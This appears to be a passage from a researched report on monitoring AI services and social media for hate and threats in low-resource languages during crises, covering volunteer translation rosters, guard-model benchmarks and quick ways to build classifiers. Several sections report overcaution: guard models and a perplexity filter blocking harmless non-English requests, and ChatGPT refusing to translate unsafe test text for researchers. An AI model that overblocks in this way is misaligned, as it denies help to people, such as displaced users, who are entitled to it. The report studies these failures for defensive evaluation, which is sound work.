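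For a safety cookbook, a developer could instead prepare threats, false evacuation orders and requests for hateful leaflets, each paired with a harmless message on the same subject. It could also include its rules and the text users see when the service refuses a request. CLEAR Global (formerly Translators without Borders) tells donors that $100 translates 1,000 words. At that rate, 2,000 sentences of ten words each would cost $2,000 per language, or $100,000 for 50 languages, though specialist translators of violent material would probably charge more. The developer could afford to translate the material into its high-risk languages in advance instead of waiting for day 2.

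### Surprise-language exercises and a seven-hour translator

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had tested rapid development of language tools before the Haiti earthquake. In its Surprise Language Exercise of 2003, sixteen research teams had one month to collect data and build tools for a language they learned about only at the start. DARPA ran a trial with Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, and then a full competition with Hindi. Franz Josef Och and Douglas Oard, who described one of the systems, concluded that a team could build a machine translation system in days.

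DARPA later ran a larger programme, LORELEI (Low Resource Languages for Emergent Incidents), which tied the exercises to disasters and scored teams at fixed intervals after announcing the language. In 2017 the surprise languages were Tigrinya and Oromo. When war broke out in Tigray three years later, Facebook still had no hate-speech classifier for Oromo. Research teams had practised on the right languages, but that work had not led to tools in the company's monitoring system. The organisers also scored teams on text they had chosen and translated beforehand, which lacked the altered spellings and new insults that reviewers meet.

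Developers can now build crisis translation tools from existing large language models. After a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck Myanmar on 28 March 2025, the Chinese embassy there launched a translation tool for Chinese, Burmese and English, based on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CGTN's *China-developed LLM helps with rescue efforts in Myanmar* (2025) reported that Beijing Language and Culture University and a national volunteer corps had built it in seven hours. The Haitian Creole system had taken sixteen times as long. DeepSeek's model must already have learned Burmese in its general training, so the developers only had to adapt it and build a website.

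Xinhua's *DeepSeek-powered translation service aids Myanmar earthquake rescue* (2025) quotes the tool's developer, Han Lintao, as saying that it was tailored to disaster response. More than 700 people had used it within days, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek AI supports Myanmar earthquake relief efforts* (2025). Neither report, one from state media and the other from a technology news site, gives any measure of the tool's accuracy. Microsoft's figures for Haitian Creole were weak evidence, but outsiders could at least see what the team had tested.

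Commercial translation now covers the languages in the case reports. Google Translate added Burmese in 2014, Amharic in 2016, and Oromo and Tigrinya in May 2022, about 18 months after the war in Tigray began. In 2024 it passed 240 languages, which is about 3% of the world's 7,000 languages but includes those with most of the speakers.

A system can cover a language and still translate it poorly. CLEAR Global wrote in its *2024 Annual Report* that generative AI translated well enough in some cases, but that the lack of data showed in languages with little digital presence. The charity sells human translation, so it has an interest in the limits of machine translation, and models have improved a great deal since 2024. A developer can test its own system on a small sample, but a clean result doesn't rule out serious errors. If two speakers check 100 translated messages and find no reversed meanings,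 the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

### Translators without Borders, now CLEAR Global

More than 1,000 Creole speakers offered to help Translators without Borders after the Haiti earthquake. The charity has since tried to have such people ready before a crisis. CLEAR Global says it has a community of more than 100,000 volunteer linguists in 148 countries and has supported work in over 220 languages. It keeps a platform that connects aid organisations with translators, writes multilingual glossaries, trains interpreters and publishes maps of who speaks which language where. It also researches how people in a crisis prefer to get information. In a 2018 survey, 28% of Rohingya refugees said they did not have enough information to make informed decisions.

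*The Future of Humanitarian Language Services* (Localization Today, 2026) reports that CLEAR Global absorbed Tarjimly, a non-profit with a phone app for interpreting, that year. Tarjimly says it works in over 250 languages and can connect a caller with an interpreter within 30 seconds at any hour. MultiLingual's *Tarjimly Becomes Part of CLEAR Global's Mission for Language Access* gives the 30-second figure without breaking it down by language, but a caller who needs Arabic will probably wait less than one who needs Tigrinya.

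The size of the roster calls for the same caution. CLEAR Global reported over 60,000 linguists in its 2024 accounts and over 100,000 on its website. The merger announcement gave over 200,000, the same number Tarjimly claimed on its own. Registered volunteers may have moved or lost interest, or may be fleeing the crisis themselves. For monitoring, a company needs to know how many people in a given language would answer a message the same night, which it can learn only by contacting them from time to time.

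CLEAR Global's finances are fragile. Its *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) show revenue of $5.9 million in 2024, of which $1.9 million was the estimated value of donated translation. The charity spent $134,000 more than it received and ended the year with debts exceeding its assets by $345,000. It owed one of its directors $239,000 on an interest-free loan that first fell due in October 2022, and the director agreed to wait until December 2025 for repayment. Its cash would have covered about two months of spending, against a goal of six.

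Those accounts describe the year before the United States froze its foreign aid. CLEAR Global then launched an urgent appeal, which MultiLingual reported in *As U.S. Aid Freeze Threatens Life-Saving Language Access for Millions*. The programmes at risk included its data platform on language use, which provides the kind of map a monitoring team would want. The organisation survived, and in November 2026 it was raising money through its campaign *Give every language a voice*, in which it blamed shrinking humanitarian budgets.

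Government rosters can also shut down. The National Language Service Corps, whose volunteers supplied language skills to dozens of US federal agencies, announced that it would close on 14 March 2026, according to the Fair Observer opinion article *Dismantling the NLSC Threatens America's Language Readiness* (2025). An AI developer whose crisis plan relies on another organization's roster should check every few months that it still exists.

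### Translating and reviewing compared

| Part of surge translation | Use in safety monitoring |
|---|---|
| Roster of speakers | Carries over if the company has vetted the people and knows who is available |
| Glossaries and place names | Carry over, with slurs and allusions added and frequent revision |
| Language maps | Carry over, and show which languages to expect when fighting reaches a district |
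| Text prepared in advance | Carries over with different contents |
| Spelling conversion | Carries over, and is simpler because the software only reads |
| Group chat among volunteers | Works for discussing words, but not for sharing private messages |
| Recruiting through friends | Risky when the country is divided |
| Volunteers reading raw messages | Needs a new basis, because the senders have not agreed to it |

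People who texted 4636 wanted strangers to understand them, but somebody planning an attack may want only allies to understand, which makes intent harder to judge. When more than one worker read the same message to 4636, pairs of workers agreed on the emergency category 94% of the time, excluding one category that the instructions had explained badly and another that workers had used when they were unsure. At that rate, seven people reading the same message would have disagreed about one time in five, whereas the seven experts in the DAIR study of Tigray initially disagreed on 71% of posts. The Haitian workers agreed only 56% of the time about threats, the category closest to a reviewer's work, but fewer than ten repeated reports fell into it.

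A faithful translation can hide the harm in a post. A volunteer who translated the Amharic post from the Tigray war as "Clean the cockroaches" would have been accurate, but an English-speaking reviewer might have taken it for a remark about housekeeping. Translators for monitoring teams therefore need space for notes and an instruction to explain any phrase whose literal meaning would mislead an outsider.

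It is usually better for reviewers who speak the language to decide without translating. The organisers in Haiti estimated that translating a message took about five times as long as choosing a category for it. In the first section's invented crisis, 189 reviewers can clear the queue if each decision takes a minute, but the service would need 1,132 if each decision also required a five-minute translation. The difference would be larger for an AI assistant, because a conversation can be much longer than a text message. Machine drafts reduce the time translation takes, and the team can keep human translation for cases that a specialist in the rules has to see.

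The volunteers argued about privacy, even though survivors had sent their messages to be read. Munro wrote in 2012 on his blog, Jungle Light Speed, that most people in the project opposed putting the messages on a public map, and that doing so exposed the identities of people at risk. Microsoft also received copies of the messages to train its system and was still removing personal details from them when Lewis published his paper.

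Users of an AI assistant have not asked strangers to read their conversations, so a developer can't show those conversations to 1,000 people who signed up that week. Newcomers can do work that involves no user data, such as translating warnings, explaining slang or writing test messages, while a few vetted reviewers read the flagged conversations, with names and contact details hidden where possible.

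**Vetting.** Munro recommends finding volunteers through strong social ties, because those who joined through friends tended to stay. He also recommends ten local workers for every international one. Both recommendations suit an earthquake, when almost everyone wants the same thing. In a civil war, a recruiter who follows chains of friends will probably end up with volunteers from one ethnic group or party. A company would have to recruit through several chains of friends in different communities, which takes longer, and check each recruit's work against examples with known answers. Local staff should still do most of the reading, but they may need to be spread across more than one country.

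Aid organisations depend on all sides letting them work. If a humanitarian translator helped a company remove one army's posts, that army could treat the translator's colleagues as enemies. Some translation groups also take sides openly. Respond Crisis Translation, a network that serves migrants, supplied interpreters in spring 2026 to a flotilla trying to break the siege of Gaza and called the voyage a historic moment for the Palestinian liberation movement. The network is entitled to take a side, but a company that used it to review posts about Gaza would struggle to convince Israelis that the decisions were fair. A company can ask aid translators for glossaries and translated safety advice, and hire its own reviewers to decide which posts to remove.

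One online volunteer refused to translate an aid organisation's manual for free, arguing that its staff drew salaries and that somebody in Haiti should be paid for the work. The argument applies more strongly to a technology company, which would also be competing for scarce translators. Munro wrote that no professional translators of Haitian Creole were sitting idle after the earthquake. CLEAR Global already earns $1.6 million a year from its programmes, much of it in fees for services. A technology company could pay it, or a similar organisation, to maintain glossaries and train speakers between crises, so that a crisis draws on a larger pool of translators instead of taking them away from hospitals.

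## Tests of automated classifiers in low-resource languages

The first section calculated the number of reviewers from invented error rates. Several research teams have measured real error rates, which vary greatly even for a single system. Perspective, a widely used detector of toxic language, scored 90% on one test of Arabic hate speech and 10% on another, mainly because the second test used ordinary tweets instead of sentences written for testing.

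### Hate speech in Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya

The best test in the languages of the Tigray war uses real posts. For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) collected tweets from 2012 to 2023 in fifteen African languages by searching for insults and controversial terms, some of which came from followers of local influencers. Native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral.

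The team trained a small language model, AfroXLMR-76L, on the labelled tweets in all fifteen languages. They compared it with GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general-purpose model of 2024, which they gave a definition of each category and 20 labelled examples.

| | Amharic | Oromo | Tigrinya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the tweets that are hateful | 45% | 46% | 58% |
| Agreement among labellers (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
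| F1 for hate, trained model | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| F1 for hate, GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| F1 for hate if a program flagged every tweet | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The last row is calculated from the first and shows that an F1 score means little by itself. In Tigrinya, a program that flagged every tweet as hate would have scored higher than GPT-4o. The trained model's 0.85 is much better, but if its precision and recall were equal, it wrongly flagged about one in five of the tweets that were not hateful. OpenAI has released far stronger models since GPT-4o, so the gap between the two approaches may have closed.

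The trained model also needed many examples. The collection had only 150 hateful tweets in Yoruba, a Nigerian language, and the trained model scored 0.12 for hate in that language, while GPT-4o scored 0.53. On the first day of a crisis, the number of examples available in most low-resource languages will be closer to Yoruba's than to Tigrinya's.

Labellers marked 2,251 of the 2,940 hateful Tigrinya tweets as attacks based on politics and only 573 as attacks based on ethnicity. Some of the political attacks may be aimed at an ethnic group, as with *woyane*. But under rules that protect only ethnic groups, most of these tweets would train a classifier to flag speech that the rules seem to allow.

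Muhammad and colleagues advise against using models trained on their data to remove posts automatically. They want native or near-native speakers to check the decisions, because the risk of false positives is high.

### Guard models in English and in African languages

A hate-speech classifier is too narrow for an AI developer, which has to check private conversations on every subject. The developer can instead use a guard model, a language model trained or prompted to classify the inputs and outputs of other AI systems.

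*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether systems that work well in English at judging if an assistant followed its rules also work well in ten African languages, including Hausa, Swahili, Luganda and Zulu. The team started with questions that health workers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries had written to provoke bad answers. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for an assistant. Two other models then wrote one conversation in which the assistant followed the rules and one in which it broke them, so the labels came from how the team generated the conversations. The team translated everything into the ten languages with Google Translate.

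The table gives F1 scores for eight of the 15 systems. The last two are general-purpose models, and the others are guard models.

| System | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | Conversation and rules in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard (8B) | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| CultureGuard (8B) | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
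| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (671B) | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The numbers in brackets are model sizes in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. All the systems except PolyGuard scored lower when the conversation was in an African language. If about half the conversations broke the rules, as the design implies, a program that flagged everything would score 0.67, as good as several of the guard models.

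Eleven of the 15 systems did better when the rules stayed in English, so a developer in a hurry probably needs to translate them only for human reviewers who don't read English.

The conversations were probably easy to judge, since the English scores were near 1. Llama and Qwen models generated them, and models from the same families were among the best at judging them. The drop in scores from English to the African languages is more informative than any single score.

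*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test covering ten African languages, including Amharic and Oromo. The model Grok 3 invented scenarios for each country, including ethnic tensions and political grievances, and wrote two harmful and two harmless requests for each scenario. Three native speakers labelled every request, and reviewers corrected the machine translations. Nearly half of the guard models had an F1 score of 0.53 or less at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing.

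General-purpose models did better than guard models in both studies, although at one size the guard version of gpt-oss beat the ordinary one. General-purpose models probably did better because a large one has learned more of each language from its training text, while the extra training that turns a model into a guard is mostly in English. They are more expensive to use, since a developer would have to run a large model on every message.

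Systems also differ in whether they block too much or too little. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) covers guards for AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. Outside English, open models with 17 to 30 billion parameters tended to block too much, and every guard that blocked too little had fewer than 10 billion. Testing only in English revealed neither problem. The effects were largest in low-resource languages, but nobody on the team read Swahili or Amharic, so mistranslations may have caused part of them.

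None of these tests used conversations with a humanitarian assistant, such as a chatbot that tells displaced people where to find a clinic. *UbuntuGuard* comes closest, because many of its questions concern health or the law. Overblocking would do the most damage in a humanitarian assistant, because its users may have nowhere else to ask.

### Comparing systems with native speakers

A classifier's score is easier to judge next to a person's score on the same task. Sabadin and colleagues compared the two using HateCheck, a set of short test sentences, and its multilingual version, whose sentences native-speaking experts wrote or checked. In each language they used about 140 hateful sentences without slurs, swearing or open insults, and about 900 harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as one that quotes an insult to condemn it.

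*Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) reports that, in a review of 56 detection studies, only 30% fully addressed hate expressed without slurs. Such hate matters in a war, when it can take the form of lists of supposed traitors or phrases like "clean the cockroaches."

The five systems were a keyword list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models. Sabadin and colleagues measured the probability that a system gives a hateful sentence a higher score than a harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Native speakers scored between 0.70 and 0.99 on a comparable measure. As noted in the first section, the systems scored lower than native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, and the gaps ranged from 6 to 55 points. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers set a low standard by calling 55% of the harmless sentences hateful.

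The larger guard models were much better than the small one in nine languages but hardly better in the other two.

| | Average of nine languages | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native speakers | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The larger Qwen3Guard missed 77% of the hateful sentences in Hindi and 63% in Arabic, compared with 9% to 24% in the other languages. Azime and colleagues similarly found that models that were better at recognising harmful requests often had a larger performance gap between English and African languages. A developer that upgrades its classifier and sees the average rise should check whether the weakest languages also improved.

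None of the eleven languages is low-resource, so the gaps are probably wider in languages such as Tigrinya. The guard models were also tested on posts about other people, although their makers built them to judge requests to an AI assistant.

Sabadin and Harding are founders of Tuteliq, a company that develops software for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations, and Kingston advises it. Their argument for judging acts instead of words favours the company's own approach. This conflict of interest affects that argument more than the scores, because they tested no Tuteliq product, used public test sentences and released their code.

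### One day on Twitter

The invented example in the first section showed that a classifier's score can collapse when harm is rare, as it is on a real service. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled 240,000 tweets posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages, including Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish, and 20,000 for each of four countries, including Kenya and Nigeria. Three trained people labelled every tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful, with rates from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

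The publicly available classifiers tested were Perspective and two small general-purpose models. Their average precision, a measure that combines precision at every possible threshold, had a mean of 87% on HateCheck, 40% on the datasets that researchers usually use and 9% on the random tweets.

Average precision falls partly because hateful tweets are rare. When they make up only 0.7% of tweets, random scoring has an average precision of 0.7%, so 9% is well above chance. The rest of the fall comes from mistakes that are common in real traffic. Tweets that were rude but not hateful were 2.5 to 19 times as frequent as hateful ones, and they made up about a third of the top 50 when the best system ranked the tweets in each sample.

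Tonneau and colleagues estimate that reviewers would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hate. In Kenya that means 19,300 tweets a day. If they read only the 1% with the highest scores, they would catch 20% to 40% in most languages and countries. The first section's formula turns this into staff, at 360 items per reviewer per day:

| Kenya, per day | Reviewing the top 10% | Reviewing the top 1% |
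|---|---|---|
| Tweets to read | 19,300 | 1,930 |
| Reviewers needed | 54 | 6 |
| Hateful tweets found, out of about 300 | 240 | 60 to 120 |
| Found per reviewer | 4 or 5 | 10 to 20 |

In the first column, recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 9.9%. The stronger classifier in the first section had the same recall but a false-positive rate of 1%, which now looks optimistic. At the measured rate, the hypothetical service in that section would need about 550 reviewers in calm conditions instead of 58, and about 1,670 in the crisis instead of 189. A team of ten would do better to review only the highest-scoring messages and accept that it will miss most of the harm unless users or partner organisations report it.

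The Kenyan figures are rough because the sample contained only 31 hateful tweets. If the system caught 25 of them, its true recall could be anywhere from 64% to 91%. Companies have better information than the researchers did, including user reports, an account's history and their own private classifiers. The general-purpose models in the test were small ones from 2024. On the other hand, none of the eight languages is low-resource, and the tweets came from an ordinary day, when hateful vocabulary was not changing from week to week.

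### Where low-resource languages did no worse

Researchers have often found that AI models' safeguards against harmful requests are weaker in some languages than in others, but the weaker languages are not always the low-resource ones. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. Many configurations were the same model with different randomness settings, so the 22 are not 22 separate models. On a second set of requests, 22 of 53 configurations showed the same pattern.

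The study measured refusal rather than detection, and a model that declines harmful requests in a language may still be unable to pick out a threat among thousands of harmless messages in it. Some unhelpful answers also aren't refusals. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with harmful requests in African languages only because they wrote the language too badly. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in one family of models and judged that 2.2% of its answers reflected a failure to understand, too few to explain their result.

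*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) describes a research competition on detecting hate speech in Assamese, Bengali, Bodo and English. Bodo, spoken in north-eastern India, had the fewest resources of the four, yet the best system scored 0.85 in Bodo and 0.81 in English. The organisers put this down partly to data quality. Labellers agreed with each other far more often on the Bodo posts than on the English ones, and the Bodo posts were easier on average.

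In *HateDay*, the best system had an average precision of 43% on Indian tweets and 31% on Nigerian ones, but only 12% on American ones, although researchers have labelled far more American data. Across the twelve samples, the amount of labelled data did not predict how well a system performed. Performance was more closely related to whether researchers had studied hate against the groups being attacked in the tweets (a correlation of 0.76). Political hatred, for example, was common in the tweets but rarely studied.

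This may be the most important finding for a crisis. A company with thousands of old examples from a country could still miss most of the hate if a war has turned people against a group that those examples hardly mention. The correlation is only suggestive, because it rests on twelve samples, each with at most three or four hundred hateful tweets.

### Why test scores mislead

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 published test sets, 27 of them concerned with safety, and scored each from 0 to 2 on nine qualities. Only seven of the safety sets focused on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten that measured general language ability. Only one safety set came with evidence of use in a production system. The first author scored the sets, and the second author rescored 12 of them. Their scores matched exactly in 51% of cases and were within one point in 92%, so the audit is more reliable about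 broad patterns than about any one test set.

Many test sets are translated from English, and translation can remove the harm they are supposed to contain. One team that Mustafa and Wu reviewed had to stop translating with ChatGPT because it refused to translate unsafe text and sometimes altered it. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to check 945 translated requests in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and 106 had noticeable errors. In one of them, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". A classifier that correctly allows that translation is scored as having missed a harmful request.

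Filtering out bad translations creates a different bias. Abdullahi and colleagues kept only conversations and rules that an automated check rated above 70%. This reduced the Igbo test items from 388 to 98 and eliminated Tumbuka, a language of Malawi. It left the text that machine translation handles best. Such a test would overstate the performance of a system that translates messages before classifying them, because the system would fail on the messages the researchers had discarded.

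Scores are also based on past posts. The tweets in *AfriHate* end in 2023, and Muhammad and colleagues divided them into training and test sets by label, not by date. A model could therefore learn a wartime insult from one tweet and recognise it in another from the same week. This split is reasonable for comparing models, but it does not show how a classifier trained before a war performs once the war has produced new insults. A developer could estimate this by training on tweets up to a certain month and testing on later ones.

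A classifier's average score over several languages may not reflect its performance in any of them. WildGuard, a guard model, scored 0.79 on Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, and 0.02 on Tamil, which is also spoken there. The average of 0.41 would suggest mediocre performance in both. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 0.67 on Singlish and almost 0 on Chinese. Chinese has plenty of text and labelled data, so a lack of data cannot explain that result. A developer that buys a classifier should not assume that it works even in widely spoken languages.

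Differences between languages can also arise by chance when the test is small. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a system with the same 10% error rate in ten languages were tested on 100 cases in each, the best and worst languages would still appear to differ by about nine percentage points. Reliably detecting a language whose error rate is ten points higher takes about 200 cases, and detecting a five-point difference takes about 800. In *UbuntuGuard*, the systems made the most errors in Nyanja (44%) and Luganda (42%) when the rules were translated too, but those languages had only 39 and 74 test items. Both are probably among the harder languages, but their exact ranking is unreliable.

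Most tests don't reflect how people actually write. Of the 27 safety sets, 18 made no allowance for dialects or code-switching, although the two scorers agreed least often on ratings of this kind. Two of the three sets that focused on dialects or code-switching came from Singapore. Even *AfriHate*, which uses real tweets, excluded those that labellers judged to be in another language, so its scores leave out some of the messages that language identification would get wrong. Regional differences in meaning also complicate labelling. For example, *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south.

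Only five of the 27 test sets systematically measured how much harmless text a system blocks. One of the five covered filters that flag any text to which a language model assigns a low probability, on the theory that attackers write strangely. The filters blocked 87% of harmless questions in Bengali and 98% of harmless questions that mixed languages. A service that relied on such a filter would probably not answer someone who asked, half in Oromo and half in English, how to stop a wound bleeding.

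## Experiments in building a classifier within days

Developers can now train a classifier in minutes once they have labelled examples, so in a crisis they spend most of their time finding people who can label messages and finding harmful messages for them to label. They can also start without labels, but will miss more harmful messages.

| Route | Labels needed in the language | Time to a first version | Typical failure |
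|---|---|---|---|
| Translate-then-classify | None | Hours | The insult disappears in translation |
| Cross-lingual transfer | None | Hours, with a ready-made classifier | Misses slurs that exist only in that language |
| A few hundred local labels | 50 to 500, plus a test set | Days | Learns one topic and treats other hate as harmless |
| Large model with a written policy | 0 to 20 | Hours | Misses veiled hostility |
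| Small classifier built on local text | Thousands | Weeks to collect, minutes to retrain | Fails where the underlying model knows the language badly |

The set-up times are estimates, not measurements from a crisis.

### Translating first

Translate-then-classify needs only a translation system and an English classifier. In *ALTO*, Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026) tested it on abuse of women in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. They translated each text into English with Google Translate and classified it with Learning from the Worst, a widely used hate speech classifier. In Swahili, this method caught 47% of the abusive texts and had an F1 score of 0.50, below the 0.55 that flagging every text would have scored. Its F1 score was 0.69 in Arabic. In French it was 0.62, about the same as flagging every text.

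Native speakers read 20 of the translations in each language and found that the software often missed recent or veiled abuse. In the collection by Muhammad and colleagues, native speakers had labelled one Oromo tweet abusive, but its published English version begins, "This is a suction cup that relies on Burst". Even a correct translation can remove an insult, as when *aboki* becomes "friend".

Translating the training data instead of the messages can fail in the same way. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that Singapore's government technology agency built for local use. The team had a language model translate Singaporean comments into Malay and Tamil to get more examples, but the classifier's scores fell, so they removed the translations. They suspect that the language model softened or misunderstood the abuse.

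### Transferring from other languages

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, built a classifier for 100 languages by training on 13. They started from XLM-R, a model that had already learned to represent text in 100 languages as lists of numbers, and worked in four steps:

1. They machine-translated a set of harmful requests into all 100 languages and averaged XLM-R's representations of the requests in each language.
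2. They grouped languages whose averages lay close together, which gave eight clusters.
3. They chose one or two well-resourced languages from each cluster, including Hindi, Arabic and Swahili.
4. They translated about 30,000 labelled texts from conversations with AI models into the chosen languages, and trained XLM-R to mark them safe or unsafe.

The larger version of CREST had an average F1 score of 0.85 in 11 low-resource languages it had not been trained on, including Hausa, Pashto and Javanese. Its score in English was 0.86.

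The gap is probably so small because the tests were easy. Bansal and Mishra machine-translated the test sets as well as the training data, so the classifier was tested on the same kind of language it was trained on. Three of the six test sets contain only harmful requests, so a program that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. In a fourth, JailbreakBench, half the requests are harmless. The classifier scored between 0.69 and 0.78 on it in the 11 languages, while flagging everything would score 0.67. On a set of untranslated, culturally specific material, it scored 0.57. Bansal and Mishra, who work for the security company Repello AI, acknowledge this weakness.

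XLM-R's languages include Amharic, Burmese and Oromo, but CREST's 11 test languages do not. XLM-R did not learn Tigrinya or Haitian Creole at all.

Transfer has worked much worse for hate speech. Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* that a classifier with no local labels does worse than naive guessing. This is probably because hate often depends on words that exist in only one language, whereas a request for bomb-making instructions means the same in Hausa and English. Transfer should therefore help an AI assistant refuse dangerous requests on the first day, but developers should not rely on it to recognise incitement.

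### Adding a few hundred local labels

Röttger and colleagues measured how much each additional label helps. To simulate a shortage of labels, they drew between 10 and 2,000 posts at random from existing labelled collections in each of five languages (Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Arabic and Italian), trained a model on them and repeated the process with ten different draws. In some runs they first trained the model on 20,000 English posts. Training on the local posts took an average of three and a half minutes per multilingual model, on ordinary processors.

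They found that the score rises with the logarithm of the number of labels:

F = a + b × ln(N)

Here N is the number of local labels, and a and b are constants for each language and model. Under this formula, each doubling of N adds the same amount to the score. That amount was 1 to 3 points out of 100 for a model first trained on a set of difficult English posts, and 2 to 6 for a single-language model. Going from 1,000 labels to 2,000 therefore adds no more than going from 200 to 400, but requires five times as many new labels.

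*Data-Efficient Hate Speech Detection via Cross-Lingual Nearest Neighbor Retrieval* (2025) repeats the comparison in eight languages and adds a more efficient way to use foreign data. Software searches about 266,000 labelled posts in other languages for those most similar to the local examples, and the model trains on both sets. The table gives macro F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts), averaged over the eight languages.

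| Local labels | Local labels only | After 20,000 English posts | With 200 similar foreign posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 500 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 2,000 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Foreign examples add 10 to 12 points when there are 20 local labels, but only about one point when there are 200. The results in the English column are slightly optimistic, because they use the best of three English collections for each language, and a developer in a crisis would not know which one to pick.

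In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*, Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023) built classifiers in five languages, starting from models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. These classifiers did far better than those trained on the local labels alone, but they only outperformed classifiers first trained on English posts when those posts came from a different kind of source than the local ones.

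None of these languages is low-resource in the sense used here. Muhammad and colleagues tested a similar method on 15 African languages. It averaged 0.53 with 20 examples, compared with 0.78 for a model trained on their full collection. With 20 examples, it scored only 0.40 in Tigrinya and 0.41 in Oromo.

Unlabelled text can help too. *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) reports that further training on African social media posts raised a model's average score on the same collection from 0.65 to 0.69. In Oromo the score rose from 0.67 to 0.74. The starting score was well below the 0.76 that Muhammad and colleagues got from a model of the same name, so part of the gain may only make up for a weak start. But developers can do this training before a crisis, without asking anyone to read abuse.

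These experiments required more labelled data than their small training sets suggest. Röttger and colleagues also used 300 to 500 labelled posts per language to tune the training and 1,000 to 2,000 to test the result. Their datasets were 12% to 42% hateful, so a random 200 posts contained dozens of hateful ones. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a random 200 messages would usually contain none.

More local labels sometimes made the classifier worse at detecting hate speech outside the topic they covered. The Arabic posts came from a search for words linked to hatred between Islamic sects. As the number of Arabic labels rose from 20 to 2,000, one model's score on other posts from the same collection rose from 0.61 to 0.70, but its score on HateCheck, which covers seven target groups, fell from 0.46 to 0.26. A program that never flags anything scores 0.23 on HateCheck. A developer testing only on posts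 from that search would have thought the classifier was improving.

Training first on English posts that people had written to fool classifiers protected best against this. With 20 Italian labels, a model first trained on those posts scored 0.79 on HateCheck, compared with 0.55 for one first trained on ordinary tweets.

### Giving a large model a written policy

A large language model can classify messages without further training. The developer writes out the rule, adds a few labelled examples and asks the model to judge each message. A speaker of the language can supply five examples in a few minutes. In tests by Muhammad and colleagues, GPT-4o averaged 0.63 over the 15 African languages with no examples, 0.69 with five and 0.72 with 20. Gemma 2, an open model with 27 billion parameters, went from 0.37 with no examples to 0.57 with five, but only to 0.59 with 20.

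Gaim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings*, tested models on 900 Tigrinya YouTube comments, half of them abusive:

| Model | No examples | A few examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.37 | 0.19 |

A much smaller model, pretrained only on Tigrinya and then trained on 12,317 labelled comments, scored 0.87. Small general-purpose models did not work well. Without examples, Llama labelled 97% of the comments abusive, and with examples it gave unusable answers to more than 61% of them.

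Context helped the large models. When Gaim and colleagues added the video's title and a description of its content, Claude's score with no examples in the prompt rose from 0.59 to 0.72. For an AI assistant, the closest equivalent of this context is the earlier part of the conversation.

*ALTO* reports newer results for gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI designed to judge text against a written policy. The larger version scored 0.73 in Arabic but 0.52 in Swahili, where it found only 39% of the abusive texts and wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. In Swahili and French, it missed about half of the texts that expressed hostility without a direct insult.

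The method's main advantage in a crisis is that the person who edits the policy can add a new insult in minutes, provided that someone who understands the word can reach them. Newer models probably score higher, but this advantage does not depend on the scores.

### Building a small classifier on local text

LionGuard 2, the Singaporean classifier, covers Singlish, Chinese, Malay and some Tamil. An existing OpenAI model turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, and a small network learns which lists go with harmful text. Only this network needs training, so retraining takes less than two minutes. Tan and colleagues also adapted Llama Guard 3 to the same material. That took 16 hours on a specialised chip, and the adapted model did only slightly better on Singlish.

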